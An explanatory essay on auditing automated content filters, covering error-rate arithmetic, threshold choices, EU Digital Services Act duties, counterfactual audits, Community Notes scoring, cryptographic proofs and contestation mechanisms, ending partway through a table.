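# Checking an automated filter of information: audits, public challenge and competing filters

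## What an automated filter decides and why its errors are hard to see

An automated filter is software that decides whether to show an item of information, block it, label it, rank it lower or leave it out of an answer. The items can be posts, videos, web pages or a chatbot's replies. The filter's operator is the company or body that runs it and can change it. People submit far more to a large service than any staff could read, so software makes the first decision on most items, and often the only one.

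Checking a filter means finding out how often it errs and on whose material. This is difficult for an outsider, partly because of the arithmetic of rare events and partly because the people affected by an error usually cannot see it.

### From rule to action

A filter that enforces a rule has four parts: the rule, a model, a threshold and an action. People write the rule, for instance "no threats of violence". The model, trained on examples that people labelled, only gives each item a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to break the rule. People also set the threshold, which is the score above which the filter acts. The operator chooses the action, such as removal, a lower rank, a label or a refusal.

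Some invented cases show how this works on different services:

- On a social feed, a woman writes that she will murder her brother for giving away the end of a series. The model scores the post 0.83 as a threat. The threshold for demotion is 0.8, so the post stays up but sinks to where almost nobody scrolls.
- A video site runs an upload filter for copyright. The score measures how closely the soundtrack matches recordings that rights holders have supplied. A wedding video with forty seconds of a pop song in the background scores above the threshold, and the upload fails.
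- A search engine has a rule against pages that exist only to catch clicks. A small clinic has copied one paragraph onto a separate page for each town it serves. The pages score as spam and drop from the first screen of results to the ninth.
- A chatbot's operator forbids help with poisoning. A nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller damages the liver, the model scores her question as dangerous, and the chatbot declines to answer.

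Blocking an item that the rules allow is a false block, so each of these cases is one if the rules allowed the item. The opposite error is a missed item, which the rules forbid but the filter lets through.

Demotion belongs in this list even though it removes nothing. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines, counts it as content moderation alongside removal. Leerssen (2020), in *The Soap Box as a Black Box*, explains that demotion matters because a feed controls exposure to a piece, whereas a newspaper editor controls access to it, and exposure is most of what an author needs on a large platform. He cites YouTube's statement that 70% of viewing there came through its recommendations.

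### A million items

Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 items, of which 10,000 break the rules. Its error rates sound acceptable, since it misses 5% of the forbidden items and wrongly blocks 2% of the permitted ones.

The filter blocks 9,500 of the 10,000 forbidden items and lets 500 through. It also blocks 2% of the 990,000 permitted items, or 19,800. So it blocks 29,300 items in all, about 68% of which are permitted.

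The result comes from the rarity of violations. Write p for the share of items that break the rules, m for the rate at which the filter misses them, and f for the rate at which it blocks permitted items. Then the share of blocked items that were permitted is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p].

With the same filter, the share of blocks that are wrong falls to 16% if 10% of items break the rules, and rises to 95% if only 0.1% do. The same software can therefore work tolerably on a forum full of spam and be wrong in nearly every block it makes on a forum where almost everyone follows the rules.

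A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The filter in the example decides 979,700 of the million items correctly, so its operator could truthfully report that it is 98% accurate, but a filter that never blocked anything would be 99% accurate. The DSA requires operators to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. These indicators are useful only if they show the two kinds of error separately and the reader also learns how common violations are.

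An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of authors. An overall false-block rate of 2% might be 1% for nine-tenths of authors and 11% for the remaining tenth, who write in a dialect that the model handles badly.

### Who sets the threshold

The operator can reduce false blocks by raising the threshold, but the filter will then miss more of what it should block. In the table below, the middle row is the example just given, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same model at a lower and a higher threshold.

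| Threshold | Forbidden items missed | Permitted items blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 (1%) | 59,400 (6%) | 86% |
| Middle | 500 (5%) | 19,800 (2%) | 68% |
| High | 2,000 (20%) | 4,950 (0.5%) | 38% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the high one unblocks 14,850 permitted items and lets through another 1,500 forbidden ones, a ratio of roughly ten to one. Most people would accept that trade if the forbidden items were advertisements for fake watches, but not if they were attempts to recruit children for sexual abuse. In that case, they might well prefer the low threshold, even with its 59,400 false blocks.

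Decision theory can make the choice precise, but it can't make it for anyone. If the score is a true probability, and the aim is to keep total harm as low as possible, the filter should act whenever the score exceeds

C_f / (C_f + C_m),

where C_f is the harm of a false block and C_m the harm of a missed item. Someone who thinks a missed item nine times as bad as a false block should set the threshold at 0.1; someone who thinks them equally bad should set it at 0.5. No measurement of the filter yields that ratio. It is a judgement about values, and the two harms also land on different people: missed items hurt readers and the targets of abuse, while false blocks hurt authors and those who would have liked to read them.

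A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once, and an operator can ease the trade-off between them by sending items with middling scores to human reviewers. But with any model, someone still has to choose the score threshold, and at present that is normally the operator.

### Why the errors stay out of sight

People who see a threat or scam that the filter missed can get angry and report it. A wrongly blocked item leaves no visible gap in a feed or in search results, so readers don't know there is anything to complain about. This probably skews the complaints an operator receives towards missed items, and so adds pressure to set a stricter threshold.

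Authors are somewhat better placed, at least when the filter removes something outright. When a post is demoted instead, it stays up, and the author sees only that few people have read it. A filter may have pushed it down, the ranking software, which is mostly designed to predict what will hold people's attention, may have predicted little interest, or the post may have been dull. Leerssen stresses that users help to determine what a feed shows by what they upload, follow and click on, so even the operator does not fully control the outcome. He also describes how platforms, from 2016 on, began to change their ranking to deal with material that they considered undesirable but did not prohibit. An author whose post was demoted for this reason could read all the rules and find that the post broke none of them.

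*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) notes that sellers and other businesses also often cannot tell whether a prominent place reflects relevance, payment or the platform's preference for its own products. The paper lists fifteen objectives, besides giving the user independent advice, that may shape a ranking.

European law closes part of this gap. The European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* mentions the frustration of finding that "the reach of our posts is inexplicably reduced", and the Act requires operators to explain demotions as well as removals. They must do so only when they act because they consider the item illegal or contrary to their terms, so a post that ranks low because the software predicted few clicks comes with no explanation.

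Errors are also hard to see because outsiders ordinarily have no access to the operator's records of blocked items, scores and thresholds. In the example, a reviewer who drew blocked items at random would find that two out of every three were blocked by mistake, so an afternoon's work would expose the problem. A reviewer without the blocked items can't do this check. Anyone can look through the items the filter let past, but only about one in 1,940 of them breaks the rules, so reading at random is an impractical way to find the ones it missed.

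The operator's records show what the filter decided, but not which decisions were wrong. Until somebody carefully judges a sample of those decisions again against the rule, even the operator does not know the filter's error rates.

### One filter for everyone

An author rejected by one newspaper can try another. When a single operator's filter serves nearly all the readers an author wants to reach, a false block comes closer to silencing the author, and the same software will probably block similar items too. Readers are also less likely to notice the error. Someone who uses two search engines may notice that one omits a page, but someone who uses only one has nothing to compare it with. The threshold for blocking is a judgement about values, and a single filter applies it to millions of people who would have chosen differently.

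Franck and Peitz say a platform has "recommendation power" when it can steer what users choose and businesses depend on it to reach those users. Some of these platforms are very large. YouTube has 416.6 million monthly users in the EU, Google Search 364 million and TikTok 135.9 million, according to company figures listed by the European Commission.

A single filter has advantages, because reviewers have only one set of rules to read and one system to examine, and a correction reaches everyone. Adding filters doesn't help by itself, since different filters can make mistakes on the same items.

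### What European law already requires

The DSA gives people outside the company several ways to check or challenge its decisions. A hosting service that removes or demotes a user's item as illegal or contrary to its terms must send that user a statement of reasons, including whether software took part in the decision. If the service is an online platform, the user then has at least six months to complain to it for free, and the platform may not settle the complaint by automated means alone. The user can also take the dispute to an out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified, though its rulings do not bind the platform. The largest services must also assess each year the risks that their systems pose to, among other things, freedom of expression and elections, and must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet their duties under the Act. Researchers can ask these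 services for data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) distinguishes a route for vetted researchers, who can request data to study these risks, from a broader right to data that is already publicly accessible on the service.

A service's duties depend on its type and size. The basic duties cover online services of any size that carry or store other people's information, but small firms are exempt from some of them, such as the complaint and dispute-body rules. The strictest tier starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It includes Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, YouTube, Google Search and Bing, as well as shops and app stores. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* gives the total as 28 services. The Commission supervises this tier, while national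 authorities enforce the rules against all other services. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, puts the maximum fine for a very large service at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Digital Services Act's top tier as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, calls it the first AI chatbot to come under the Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

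It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the Act's rules cover. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it answers questions and can also search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation rests on the search function's 159.1 million users, while most people's experience of ChatGPT is the chat, which can answer without searching. They see a case for treating the chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must still assess. The designation as a search engine also limits how people can complain. The Act's internal complaint systems and dispute bodies are for users of online platforms, so on the Act's wording a publisher whose site ChatGPT's search never cites can use neither.

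The DSA mixes several ideas about how to check a filter, and their supporters disagree about which should come first. Some want audits by people who do not work for the operator and who have a stated standard to measure the filter against. Others want the people a filter affects to be able to dispute its decisions, or the rule behind them, and force a review. A third group wants users to be able to choose among rival filters, including middleware, which is third-party software that filters or ranks a platform's content on the user's behalf. The last group wants the public to have a say in what a filter is for and where its threshold sits before anyone measures how well it performs.

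## The case for inspection

In the late 1990s many American schools, libraries and parents installed software that blocked websites. The companies that sold it compiled lists of sites to block, and many encrypted their lists, partly to stop competitors from copying them. A site's owner could discover a false block only by trying to open the site on a computer running the software. In March 2000 two programmers, Eddy Jansson and Matthew Skala, published a program that decrypted the list in Cyber Patrol, a widely sold filter. Mattel, the toy company whose subsidiary made Cyber Patrol, sued them for copyright infringement.

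The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 was about to make such research riskier still. From October 2000, it forbade people to break a technical lock on a copyrighted work. Under the same law, the Librarian of Congress decides every three years which kinds of work to exempt. The final rule in the Federal Register (2000) required those who wanted an exemption to show substantial harm to lawful uses, not just inconvenience. The Copyright Office received 235 initial comments and heard 34 witnesses, and the Librarian exempted only two classes of work. One of them, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, was "lists of websites blocked by filtering software applications".

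The Librarian renewed this exemption in 2003 but narrowed it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, it now covered commercial filters that block websites, but not lists that served only to protect computers from damage or to stop email. In both periods, a researcher could decrypt a list under the exemption but took a legal risk by distributing the program that did it, because the exemption did not lift the separate ban on distributing such tools.

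The Library of Congress' *Statement of the Librarian of Congress Relating to Section 1201 Rulemaking* warned that these permissions would expire after three years unless their supporters proved the case again. The Congressional Research Service's *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2007) lists the six exemptions of November 2006, which no longer included blocklists.

A blocklist is about the easiest filter to inspect, because it contains every decision in readable form. Most filters now rely on a model that scores items written after the operator trained it. There is no list to decrypt, and a copy of the model is a very large file of numbers. Inspecting such a filter takes other methods, but the reasons for inspecting it are much the same.

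### Why inspection should keep an operator honest

A reviewer who can draw blocked items at random will also find the false blocks that nobody complains about.

This kind of review takes little work. In the earlier example, reviewers who judged 100 of the 29,300 blocks would find about 68 errors, give or take nine. The margin would be practically the same if the filter had blocked 29 million items, because it depends almost entirely on how many items the reviewers judge.

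If an operator does not know which items reviewers will sample, it cannot prepare by correcting only those. The most reliable way to pass is to run a filter that makes few errors, and the operator can use the same test to find mistakes before reviewers do. False claims about accuracy also become risky when outsiders can check them.

Inspection also benefits people who never complain. If a review finds that the model handles one dialect badly, the operator can retrain it, which helps every author who writes in that dialect, including those who never learned that the filter had demoted them.

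An audit can have these effects only if the auditor gets enough access and examines the filter that is in use. The DSA's yearly audits are a legal route to access, and researchers have worked out some technical ones.

### Two users who differ in one respect

In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) designed an audit that needs neither the operator's code nor anyone's personal data. It works only for rules that require the filter to behave similarly for inputs x and x′, for every pair in a chosen set. An input is whatever the software uses to build a feed, such as a user's past clicks and contacts.

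Cen and Shah call a rule counterfactual if it concerns what a user would have seen had one fact about them been different. A ban on targeting advertisements by sexual orientation is such a rule, since two users who differ only in orientation should then see similar advertisements. So is a requirement that medical advice about COVID-19 should not depend on whether the reader leans left or right. A rule such as "remove threats" is not counterfactual, and someone still has to read the posts to find any the filter blocked wrongly.

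The auditor has black-box access, which means that she can submit inputs and see the feeds that come out, but not how the software produced them. The users can be invented. For each pair, she proceeds as follows:

1. She runs the filter on x and on x′ and gets two feeds of m items each.
2. She treats the items in each feed as random draws from a distribution with r unknown parameters, and estimates those parameters. Call the estimates θ and θ′.
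3. She computes the distance D = (θ − θ′)ᵀ I(θ) (θ − θ′). Here I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much an item reveals about the parameters.
4. She fails the filter if D is at least (2/m) χ²ᵣ(1 − ε). The last factor is the value that a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − ε.

She chooses ε, which is the highest rate of false accusations she will accept.

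In a simplified example with invented numbers, an auditor creates two users who differ only in political leaning and collects 200 feeds for each. A public health notice appears in 30% of the first user's feeds and 42% of the second's. The standard error of the difference is about 4.8 percentage points, so the 12-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors. If the filter treated both users alike, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one comparison in 80.

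The formula gives the same answer. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Fisher information is 1/[p(1 − p)], and with the average rate of 36% for p, D is 0.0625. This is above the limit of 0.0384 at ε = 5%, so the filter fails, but below the limit of 0.0663 at ε = 1%, where it passes. A gap of three points would have passed at both levels, since the auditor would need roughly 2,000 feeds per user for a gap that small to reach even the 5% limit.

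Cen and Shah prove that, as the number of items grows, the audit wrongly fails a compliant filter with probability at most ε. With a single parameter, no other unbiased test with that false-alarm rate catches more violations (a test is unbiased if it raises the alarm more often when there is a violation than when there is none). The guarantee applies to each pair separately, so an auditor who tests 100 pairs at ε = 5% should expect about five false alarms from a compliant filter. She has to make each test less sensitive or allow for some failures.

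In theory, if two feeds pass Cen and Shah's audit, nobody could confidently tell from the later decisions of two otherwise identical people that they had seen different feeds. The auditor never observes those decisions. She estimates the parameters in a way that, under conditions the paper states, corresponds to the "most gullible user", who believes whatever the feed suggests. If even that user would form nearly the same beliefs from both feeds, other users should too.

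#### What compliance costs the operator

Operators may object that such a rule would ruin the personalised feeds their users like and their income depends on. Cen and Shah define an operator's loss from a rule as the best result it could achieve without the rule minus the best it could achieve with it, where the result is clicks, time spent or anything else the operator wants to maximise. The loss is zero if at least one of the operator's best feeds also passes the audit.

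They prove that such a feed exists if the available content is varied enough and some feature of the feed has no effect on the operator's result but a large effect on how easily an auditor can tell two feeds apart. In their example, the result depends on a feed's average but not on its spread, so the operator can keep the average that earns the most and add more varied items until the feed passes.

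This result is a theorem about what can happen. It doesn't establish that fair feeds are free, and the paper includes no measurements of a real platform's income. The example also shows how a filter could pass an audit while two users' feeds still differed on average, because the extra variety makes the difference harder to detect. Cen and Shah regard that variety as a benefit, since a mixed feed is less likely to push a reader's decisions in one direction. Someone who thinks the averages themselves should match will find this less persuasive.

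Creating suitable test users is also difficult. A platform usually infers political leaning from the accounts a person follows and the posts they like, so an auditor can hardly change the leaning without changing anything else. If she changes the followed accounts too, the feeds will differ partly because the users asked for different things. Cen and Shah mention such proxies for leaning but leave it to others to construct the pairs of test users. Their proof also assumes that the items in a feed are independent draws, but ranking software commonly avoids showing, say, five posts in a row on one subject.

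In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) replaced the second user with a baseline. The auditor compares a user's personalized feed with one the user has in some sense agreed to see, such as a chronological feed of recent posts from accounts they follow. Cen, Mądry and Shah consider this a great advantage under American free speech law, because no regulator has to decide what good content is. They acknowledge the drawback that someone who follows conspiracy theorists has a baseline full of conspiracy theories.

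Trade secret law protects filtering software in the United States, so an audit may have to rely on black-box access. Even then, an auditor with unlimited queries could reconstruct the software. An operator would therefore limit the number of queries, so the number of samples an audit needs matters. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) develops tests that tolerate small differences between feeds and derives how many samples an auditor needs.

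### A filter that anyone can rerun

Community Notes, on the social network X, is open to much closer inspection. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Software then determines whether the note appears under the post. This system filters notes and is separate from the software that ranks posts on X.

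The program at first used a simple majority rule, so whichever political side had more raters could decide. On 28 February 2022, as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) recounts, the platform switched to a method that favours notes which people of different views find helpful. The software codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

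μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

The first term, μ, is an overall mean. The rater's intercept, iᵤ, is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. X shows a note if this intercept is at least 0.4, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026).

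The next table compares two imaginary notes. The overall mean is 0.2, and the raters are neither lenient nor strict. Ninety of the hundred raters have a viewpoint factor of +1, and the other ten have a factor of −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note's intercept | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Note's viewpoint factor | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Predicted rating, plus side | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Predicted rating, minus side | 0.00 | 0.65 |
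| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Shown under the post? | No | Yes |

Note A has the higher average rating only because its supporters outnumber its opponents. Note B gets mildly favorable ratings from both sides and appears.

The software estimates all these values from the ratings, looking for values that keep prediction errors small and adding a penalty for large values. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, report that the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint factors (0.15 against 0.03). As a result, the software attributes agreement to shared viewpoint wherever it can, and a note gets a high intercept only from agreement that viewpoint does not explain. The viewpoint scale comes from the rating patterns, so nobody at X has to label raters as left or right. A note needs five ratings before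 it can get a label, and a rater's votes count only after the rater has made ten. The published code also includes further models and checks.

The system is unusual because outsiders can repeat the whole calculation. X publishes the scoring code and releases the notes, ratings and contributor data every day. According to X's *Open-source code*, a page of the program's documentation, anyone who runs the code on these files will get scores and statuses that match those in production at the time. For *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) downloaded the public data and replicated the algorithm to compare notes that users had asked for with other notes.

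Rerunning the software matters more than publishing its code. X develops the software in a private repository and exports a copy whenever it deploys an update, so someone who only reads the public copy has to trust that X is using it. Someone who runs that copy and gets the same results as X has good evidence that it is. If staff at X had quietly hidden a note about an important advertiser, the note's status would not match the one calculated from the public ratings.

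Outsiders can also change the settings, such as by raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 or weakening the penalty on intercepts, and see exactly which notes would appear or disappear. With most filters, only the operator can test such changes.

A perfect match doesn't establish that the ratings came from honest volunteers or that the notes were true. X can also change the code at any time.

Meta's version of the same idea has been harder to examine. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) asked the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its content decisions, for advice on which countries to leave out of an international launch. Meta asked the Board not to address how the algorithm works, saying the product was still changing. The Board replied that its recommendations were conditional because it lacked sufficient testing and detailed data on how the algorithm works in practice.

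### Proof that the model examined is the model in use

Few operators could publish everything, as X does for Community Notes, because a feed depends on browsing histories and private contacts, and the model may be the company's most valuable secret. An operator could let an auditor examine the model in confidence, but it could still show the auditor one model and run a cruder one on the service.

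Cryptography offers a partial solution, which starts with a commitment. The operator puts the model file and a secret random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work back from the string to the model, and the operator cannot feasibly find a different model that gives the same string. If the operator later discloses the file and the number to an auditor, she can recompute the string to check whether this is the model the operator committed to. The file should also include the threshold, since the operator could otherwise change what the filter blocks without changing the model.

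A commitment requires almost no resources, but it doesn't show that the operator used the committed model on a particular post. The operator can show this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces other people that a statement is true without giving them any further information. For example, the operator could prove that the model behind the published string gives the post a score of 0.83. Anyone can check the proof without learning the model's contents.

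*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed this combination for automated decisions, so that an authority could show it had applied the same rule to everyone. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), the operator also commits to the training data and proves that the model was trained on it. An outsider can then request a calculation on the secret data or model, for example to check for censorship, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. The paper demonstrates this on simple recommendation systems and image classifiers, which are far smaller than the largest models in use.

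The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary run of a model that size takes about a second. At 15 minutes per proof, one machine would need about 28 years to prove a million decisions. Proof methods have probably become faster since then, and many filters use much smaller models, but proving every decision on a large service still looks unrealistic.

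Proving a sample is more practical. A thousand proofs at the same speed would take just over ten days. The auditor should choose the sample after the operator has made and recorded its decisions, so that the operator has to use the committed model throughout or risk being caught. If the operator is willing to trust an auditor with the model, she can rerun the sampled decisions herself without zero-knowledge proofs, which takes only the ordinary amount of computation.

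A proof covers only the calculation it describes. An operator could prove that its model gave a post a harmless score, then bury the post with other software it had never committed to. The proof also doesn't show whether the model is good. It is most useful together with a behavioural test, in which an auditor feeds the filter chosen inputs and records the outputs. The test shows how the committed model treats people, and the proofs give some assurance that the operator has not replaced it since.

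### Seeing the code and understanding the system

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, two scholars of media and technology, made the best-known argument against relying on transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that seeing inside a system does not necessarily enable a person to understand it or hold someone responsible for it. Even the engineers who built a complex model may be unable to explain a particular result. The system's effects also depend on the staff who write the rules, the people who label examples, the advertisers and the users, so an observer has to examine all of these as well as the software.

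They add that disclosure can do harm. An operator can release so much material that the important parts are hard to find, or release a little and take credit for openness. If people learn about a wrong that nobody has the power to correct, they may become more cynical.

Much of this objection is right about publishing code. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* describes the ranking code that Twitter released in 2023 as heavily redacted and incomplete. Community Notes also supports the objection, even though its code is complete enough to run. In a study of its stability, Chuai and colleagues found that 13,202 of the 43,782 notes that X displayed, or 30.2%, later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Once a note became visible, the number of ratings rose sharply, and raters whose views differed from the note writer's increasingly voted against it. Someone could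 study the scoring equation closely without predicting this, because it depends on how people react to a displayed note.

But Chuai and colleagues discovered it by inspecting the record of ratings and statuses over time, which X had published. This suggests that supporters of inspection should ask for records of what a filter did, and for the means to test it, before they ask for code. The counterfactual audit already works this way. An auditor can establish, without knowing why, that two users get different health notices, much as a medical trial can show that a drug harms patients before anyone has found the mechanism. Repairing the filter does require finding the cause, but the operator can do that, since it has the engineers and the full system.

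The objection that an audit cannot force an operator to change its filter is harder to answer. An operator can ignore a bad result if it loses neither money nor users over it. Inspection therefore needs a regulator, a court or customers who will act on the auditor's findings. Even then, the remedy may come too late for the people in the sample. If an auditor finds that a filter wrongly blocks 11% of posts in some dialect, the operator has a reason to retrain the model, but the posts stay blocked until someone reviews them.

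## The case for public challenge

Manny Marotta, a history graduate, ran an Instagram account that reported the news of exactly a hundred years earlier. On 29 July 2021, he posted that the National Socialist German Workers' Party had elected Adolf Hitler as its leader, and included a photograph of Hitler. Instagram's software removed the post. When Marotta appealed, Instagram rejected the appeal because the post related to "violence or dangerous organizations".

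An auditor who found this post in a sample might simply record one false block. The law professors Elkin-Koren and Perel, in *Speech Contestation by Design* (2023), are more troubled that nobody could argue about the decision. In court, one side could have argued that the post might mislead or incite people, and the other that it taught history. Another court might have ruled differently. Anyone who disliked the result could have criticized the judge's reasons or campaigned to change the law. Supporters of public challenge believe that an operator may rightly let a filter decide what people can say only if those people can dispute its decisions, and the rules behind them, in a similar way.

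### Why accuracy is not enough

An audit compares a filter with a stated standard, but Elkin-Koren and Perel argue in *Beyond Compliance* that a filter which learns from examples largely sets the standard itself. A judge applies a legal definition to the facts, whereas a filter is trained on posts that people have labelled as, say, disinformation, and learns whatever patterns reproduce those labels. The operator's written rule may be a single line, but in practice the labels and the filter's threshold determine what counts as disinformation, and nobody outside the company has debated them.

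This argument goes too far for easy cases. People can see without a debate that a joke about the end of a television series is not a threat. The argument is much stronger where people who have read the same rule disagree about it in good faith, as they might over a photograph of Hitler posted without comment. An audit of such items would mostly measure whether the auditor agrees with the operator.

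Elkin-Koren and Perel add the political argument that people in a divided society will never agree on the limits of speech, but can live with rules they dislike if they accept the procedure for arguing about them. The law divides that procedure among legislatures, courts and police. YouTube combines these roles in Content ID, its system for finding copyrighted material in uploads. The company decides how close a match must be, applies that threshold to each video and carries out the removal. According to YouTube's own figures, which Elkin-Koren and Perel cite, Content ID handled 99% of the site's copyright actions in the first half of 2021.

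Another, more practical reason for public challenge is that the person affected often knows something that neither the operator nor an auditor does, for instance that she bought a licence for the song she used.

A challenge can come from that person, from a group that disputes a pattern of decisions, or from other software that works as fast as the filter.

### What one person needs

The woman whose joke about murdering her brother was at the bottom of a feed can do nothing until she learns that a filter demoted it, so she needs notice. She also needs a reason that she can answer. "Your post breaks our guidelines" doesn't tell her what to dispute. If the notice reads "our software classed this as a threat against a real person", she can explain about the television series.

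A person who challenges a filter's decision will sometimes need to see the evidence behind it as well. If her video fails a copyright check, she has to know which recording it matched, and where, before she can show that she has a licence. Operators have a reason to withhold some evidence, since spammers and terrorists would use it to get round the filter. In 2017 Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube founded a forum that keeps a secret database of digital fingerprints of alleged terrorist material. Elkin-Koren and Perel report that thirteen companies were using it by 2023, and that even its definition of terrorism was not transparent. A journalist whose footage of an armed group ends up in the database can't easily contest an entry she can't see. Operators could compromise by showing such evidence to the reviewer in confidence, but the journalist would then have to rely on the reviewer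 to spot the mistake.

The reviewer should be independent of whoever made the decision. Instagram itself judged Marotta's appeal. A reviewer who learned the rule from the same labelled examples as the filter will also tend to repeat its errors. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain decisions made solely by software, and the DSA adds certified dispute bodies outside the company.

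A successful challenge also has to lead to a remedy while the remedy is still useful. Restoring a post about a demonstration achieves little once the demonstration is over, and lifting a demotion does not bring back the readers the post has already lost.

Operators commonly feed blocked items back into training as examples of forbidden material, so a filter that wrongly blocks one video becomes more likely to block others like it. If a challenge succeeds, restoring the video does not correct the model. The operator should also correct the label, retrain the model and review similar items the filter has blocked.

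Without that last step, individual challenges barely reduce the number of wrongly blocked items. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly blocked 19,800 items out of a million. If one author in fifty challenged the decision and every challenge succeeded, 19,404 of those items would remain blocked.

### Challenges by groups

When a filter handles one dialect badly, each author who complains may win, and the operator can treat every case as an isolated mistake. Each author sees only her own case, so someone has to compare the cases to show the pattern.

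Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue for public contestability, meaning arrangements that let people outside a company, particularly in groups, challenge how it uses AI and that make the company respond. They point out that existing appeal procedures are built around individual complaints. Class actions are of limited help because they usually require a recognised legal wrong and proof of who caused it, which rules out many new problems. Some courts also require a concrete injury, so nobody can sue to prevent one. Where a court must assess each person's loss separately, the likely damages may be too low to interest a lawyer.

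Cohen and Suzor argue that a group has real power only if its members can organise and can get information from sources other than the company. Public databases of incidents could provide that information and help people who report similar errors find one another.

Cohen and Suzor also want power to be divided inside and around the company. They cite OpenAI as a warning. Its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023 without giving clear reasons, then backed down under pressure from staff and investors. A body that can simply overrule another has little incentive to explain itself. Cohen and Suzor would prefer that many partly independent people could object, such as safety auditors, engineers with professional duties, suppliers and large customers, so that a public interest group has several places to apply pressure.

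One example is robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used software to claim debts from welfare recipients. Its errors and illegality came to light through direct complaints, a social media campaign, press reports that began with a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission. This is good evidence that several channels together can succeed, though with enormous effort. People generally notice when the government demands money from them, which gave the victims an advantage that many authors affected by a filter lack.

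Group challenges favour people who are already organised. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that technology companies pay more attention to groups that bring in revenue, and propose that groups qualify for a hearing by meeting published criteria rather than by invitation. Some of these groups will want stricter filters. A charity that supports victims of harassment may have as good a case against a pattern of missed harassment as dialect speakers have against false blocks.

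### Contesting algorithms

Neither individuals nor groups can keep up with software that makes decisions in a fraction of a second. In *Contesting algorithms*, Elkin-Koren (2020) proposed using a second piece of software to challenge the filter's decisions automatically.

The proposal is based on what training rewards a filter for doing. *Contesting Algorithms*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk Elkin-Koren gave at Harvard in 2019, uses the example of a filter built to remove what rights holders define as infringing material. Rights holders supply their films and songs, and training rewards the model for finding copies. They do not supply examples of fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as teaching, criticism and parody. A lecture that quotes a film and a pirated copy of the film both contain the film, so training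 the model to recognise the film also makes it more likely to block the lecture.

Content ID flagged a video from a New York University law professor because experts in it played some of the songs they were using to explain how to compare songs in copyright cases.

The contesting algorithm would learn from different examples. Elkin-Koren and Perel suggest that courts or civil society organisations could supply its standards, and in the case of copyright its trainers might use court judgments and decisions by librarians. The procedure would work as follows:

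1. The operator's filter marks an item for removal.
2. Before anything happens to the item, the contesting algorithm scores it against its own standards.
3. If the second score also favours removal, the operator removes the item.
4. If it does not, the operator postpones the removal until a formula that uses both scores, or a human reviewer, settles the conflict.
5. The result goes back into the training of both systems.

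#### One clip, with invented scores

A film lecturer uploads a nine-minute video on how a thriller builds suspense. The video includes four clips from the thriller, 75 seconds in total, and she talks over most of them. The scores below are invented.

The operator's filter scores the video 0.95 for containing the film. This is above its threshold of 0.8, so it marks the video for removal. The contesting algorithm has learned to detect commentary, interruptions and short excerpts, and it scores the video 0.70 for being a permitted use. It raises a dispute when this score is 0.5 or above, so it disputes the removal.

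The two scores don't contradict each other. The video almost certainly contains the film, and the lecturer is probably allowed to use it. Simply asking which score is higher would therefore be a mistake. If the second score is the probability that the use is permitted, given that the film is there, then the probability of infringement is

0.95 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.285.

Suppose the procedure publishes a disputed clip when this figure is below 0.1 and otherwise sends it to a person. The table compares the lecture with two other uploads.

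| Clip | Contains the claimed work | Permitted use | Probability of infringement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thriller's last ten minutes, uncut | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.96 | No dispute; removed |
| White noise that a company claims to own | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.02 | Dispute; published automatically |
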